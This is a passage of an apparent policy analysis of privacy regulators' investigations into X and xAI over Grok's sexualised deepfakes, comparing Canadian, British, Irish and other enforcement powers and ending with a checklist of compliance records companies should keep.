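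If the reports don't satisfy Dufresne, he can go to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices and award damages. PIPEDA normally gives him a year from his own report to apply, which in this case means until June 2027. Dufresne called this route lengthy and expensive. His office published its findings against Facebook in April 2019 and didn't win at the Federal Court of Appeal until September 2024.

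PIPEDA also provides for compliance agreements, which are written undertakings that the commissioner can ask a court to enforce. The published findings describe the Grok promises only as commitments. A signed agreement would have given him a stronger remedy if the companies stopped reporting.

Dufresne wants Parliament to let him issue orders and fines, and to make privacy impact assessments compulsory for high-risk activities. The government has promised in its new AI strategy to modernise the law, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He argues that companies have too little incentive to invest in privacy from the outset when a violation costs them nothing. That is plausible, but the Grok case is weak evidence for or against it, because xAI made its first changes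 before he opened his investigation, while several governments were blocking Grok and other regulators with the power to fine were asking questions.

### The British and Irish investigations

The ICO urgently asked the companies for information on 7 January and opened formal investigations on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its inquiry two weeks later. Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

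| | Canada | UK | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | X Corp. and xAI | X Internet Unlimited Company and xAI | X Internet Unlimited Company |
| Main questions | Consent and appropriate purpose | Lawful, fair and transparent processing, and safeguards in the design | GDPR principles, lawful ground, data protection by design, impact assessment |
| Can the authority order changes? | No | Yes | Yes |
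| Maximum fine | None | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | Violation found, not resolved | Open | Open |

The ICO (2026) said it would examine the companies' legal grounds, their technical design choices and the safeguards they applied to Grok. When it opened the case, it stressed that it had not decided whether anyone had broken the law. The ICO can demand documents through an information notice, inspect a company's practices through an assessment notice and order changes through an enforcement notice. Before it fines a company, it must tell the company what it intends and consider the response.

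British fines on American companies can become final. Reddit has withdrawn its appeal against a £14.47 million fine over children's data and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). This result is more encouraging for the ICO than its long dispute with Clearview AI, though Reddit is also an easier target because it still does business in Britain.

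The ICO can sometimes get companies to change their conduct without fining them. In October 2026, it announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). A company that gets an early question from a regulator will usually spend much less by changing its practices promptly than by going through a formal case.

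The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X complied with four articles of the GDPR. Articles 5 and 6 cover the basic principles and the lawful ground for processing, and violating them carries the higher maximum fine shown in the table. Violating Articles 25 and 35, which cover data protection by design and impact assessments, carries half that maximum. Because the inquiry includes Article 35, it could directly test whether X should have assessed Grok's image features before launch. In Canada, this issue was only part of the evidence about purpose.

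Regulators count the turnover of the whole "undertaking", which can include a parent company. SpaceX became the parent of the group that owns X and xAI on 2 February 2026, so the maximum fine may also depend on SpaceX's revenue. For a group with a turnover of €15 billion, 4% would be €600 million. Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum, because they must also weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's intent and its cooperation.

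The Irish regulator must show its draft decision to the other EU authorities concerned, and if it can't resolve their objections, the EDPB decides the dispute. The Irish regulator's inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China took more than three and a half years, from September 2021 to May 2025, and ended with a fine of €530 million. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in late 2029.

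The regulator has quicker options. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. In November 2026, after a request from the regulator, X stopped training AI models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Both cases involved training data, which a company can stop using without switching off a popular feature. X might resist much harder if asked to suspend image editing.

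The Irish inquiry does not cover xAI. The one-stop-shop rule applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU, so if xAI has none, any national authority can investigate its standalone app without waiting for the Irish regulator.

### Where the online safety regulator comes in

Ofcom opened its own investigation of X on 12 January 2026 but concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the Online Safety Act's exclusion of some chatbots a gap that let the maker of the images escape while the platform "takes the heat". Data protection law applies to any controller, so the ICO can investigate both X and xAI.

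Ofcom is investigating how X dealt with illegal images on its platform, while the ICO is investigating whether the companies could lawfully use people's photographs to make them. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Companies must answer Ofcom's information requests accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine. A company under investigation by both regulators should have one person check all its answers, because the regulators cooperate closely and are likely to notice contradictions.

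### Italy, Brazil and Korea

In October 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, a dedicated nudification app, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order shows that a regulator can move within weeks when a tool has hardly any lawful use. But it covers only users in Italy, so someone in another country could still use the app to make fake nude images of an Italian woman. An offshore operator can also reopen under a new name.

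In January 2026 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, formally warned people and organisations that use Grok, ChatGPT, Clothoff and similar services that digitally undressing someone without consent can violate data protection law as well as criminal law. Warning users makes sense in Italy because most of the big developers answer to the Irish regulator.

In January 2026, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and national consumer agency jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualised pictures of real people. About three weeks later, in February, they judged X's response insufficient and ordered it to act, threatening fines. The authority can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Working with prosecutors made the threat more serious than the authority's powers alone would have.

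Korea's authority began with a preliminary review of Grok to decide whether a formal investigation was justified. This approach was slower than Brazil's, but it lets the regulator find out which company runs which feature before making any demands.

### What earlier joint statements achieved

Canada, the UK and Ireland had all opened the main investigations before the joint statement on AI imagery came out on 23 February 2026, and nothing in Dufresne's June findings seems to depend on the statement.

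For comparison, in the GPA working group's August 2023 statement on data scraping, twelve authorities told social media companies and other websites that they must protect even publicly accessible personal information from unlawful scraping. They listed measures such as limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour, watching for bots and sending legal letters to scrapers. They sent the statement directly to the companies behind YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited them to reply within about a month.

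Several companies replied, and some met with the regulators. They said they already used many of the measures and described others, including randomised account addresses, which make it harder for a program to guess the address of the next profile. In October 2024, sixteen authorities published a concluding statement that drew on these discussions. It added that companies need to use a combination of safeguards, keep them up to date, and comply with privacy law when they train AI models on data from their own platforms.

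That exchange is better evidence that large companies will talk to a group of regulators than that they will do what the group asks. The regulators learned enough from it to improve their advice, but they published no figures showing that scraping had declined, and a company that says it already follows most of the recommendations may not have changed anything.

Unlike the first scraping statement, the 2026 statement has no named addressees, no list of technical measures and no date for a reply. The working group could still add these by writing to the main developers and asking for their test results.

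The Assembly's meeting in Brussels in November 2026 would have been an obvious occasion for a follow-up on AI imagery. Guernsey Press reports that Guernsey's regulator, which provides the group's secretariat, worked on deepfakes there, among other subjects, and describes a panel on protecting children from online harm. But the resolutions it names concern other matters. The one on AI in education, which France's regulator, CNIL, presents in *AI and Education*, is about the data schools collect and use, not about pupils who make fake nudes of each other. A follow-up may still come, as the second statement on scraping came fourteen months after the first.

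### Does the statement have any force?

GRIP's *Global data regulators raise privacy concerns over AI-generated imagery* points out that the US, home to some of the biggest AI companies, is missing from the joint statement. Sceptics can point to this absence above all, though no authority from India or mainland China signed either.

A related criticism is that regulators should use the laws they have before they announce anything new. Vergnolle (2026) makes this argument about the EU nudification ban in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She found that X had submitted three annual reports on systemic risks under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok. She asks what regulators can do about more contested content if they can't enforce the law over sexual images of children, the most clearly illegal content. Her question is even harder to answer for the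 joint statement, which creates no law.

The statement shows that regulators share a reading of existing law, which the EDPB calls "the united position of 61 authorities across the world". A company can no longer plausibly argue that only one country's regulator thinks privacy law covers generated images. The signatories also include authorities with serious powers, such as those of Ireland, France, Italy and the UK, where American companies want to do business.

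The sceptics seem right that the Global Privacy Assembly statement has limited force, though the defenders seem right that agreement among regulators can reduce arguments over whether the law applies. The Grok companies' main objections, however, were about who is responsible and how good their safeguards are, and the statement settles neither question. Its promise to share information may prove more useful, for instance if one authority can build on another's technical tests.

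### Records to have ready

A company can't create convincing records after an investigation starts. Under the GDPR, it must be able to demonstrate compliance, and the regulator can demand any information it needs. The gaps in the Canadian case are a good guide to which records to keep.

| Record | What it should contain | What was missing in the Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| Product map | Every way to reach the generator, who runs it, what data it uses and who sees the result | xAI had no separate assessment of the public @Grok account |
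| Impact assessment | Dated versions, with the reason for each change | X Corp. updated its assessment eight months after Grok Imagine's launch |
| Lawful ground | The ground for each use of data, with any balancing test or proof of consent | The companies had no process for obtaining depicted people's consent |
| Safeguard tests | The prompts, the results, both error rates and the model version | The companies had no adequate evidence that the new safeguards worked |
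| Violation counts | Numbers for each product before and after every change | X Corp. reported a fall of about half without the starting figure, and xAI had no reliable count for its app |
| Incident log | The time of the first report, each decision and who made it | X Corp.'s assessment mentioned a response protocol without describing it |
| Staff instructions | Old and new versions, with the date staff received them | X Corp. gave no details of its stricter guidelines |
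| Removal log | Requests, refusals, reasons and time taken | The published findings give only the number of posts removed |

The company should also keep its contracts with developers, suppliers and joint controllers, and old versions of its privacy notices, since a regulator may ask what users had been told at an earlier date. The GDPR separately requires most controllers to keep a record of their processing, including the purposes, the types of data and people involved, the recipients and, where possible, how long they keep the data.

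These records can endanger people's privacy. An incident log rarely has to include the picture, because a hash, a link and a description are usually enough to identify it. Nobody should copy a sexual image of a child into a compliance folder. American law does require providers to preserve for a year, in secure storage with restricted access, the material they report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

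When the first letter arrives, the company should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs and check whether the regulator is asking for voluntary cooperation or using a legal power. It should also compare its answer with what it has told other authorities, and should expect to explain any apparent inconsistencies. For example, Vergnolle found that in one report under the Digital Services Act, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item".

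The answer should separate what the company has done from what it plans to do. The Canadian commissioner gave little weight to phrases such as "aims to improve". A statement such as "We introduced the new filter on 14 January, tested it with 3,000 requests and found 12 failures" would be more useful to him, even though it admits failures.

A company can practise for an investigation by having someone outside the product team pick a reported picture at random and ask for its complete history, from the uploaded photograph to the reply to the person shown. Within two working days, the company should be able to find out which version of the filter let the picture through, who saw the report and when the picture came down.
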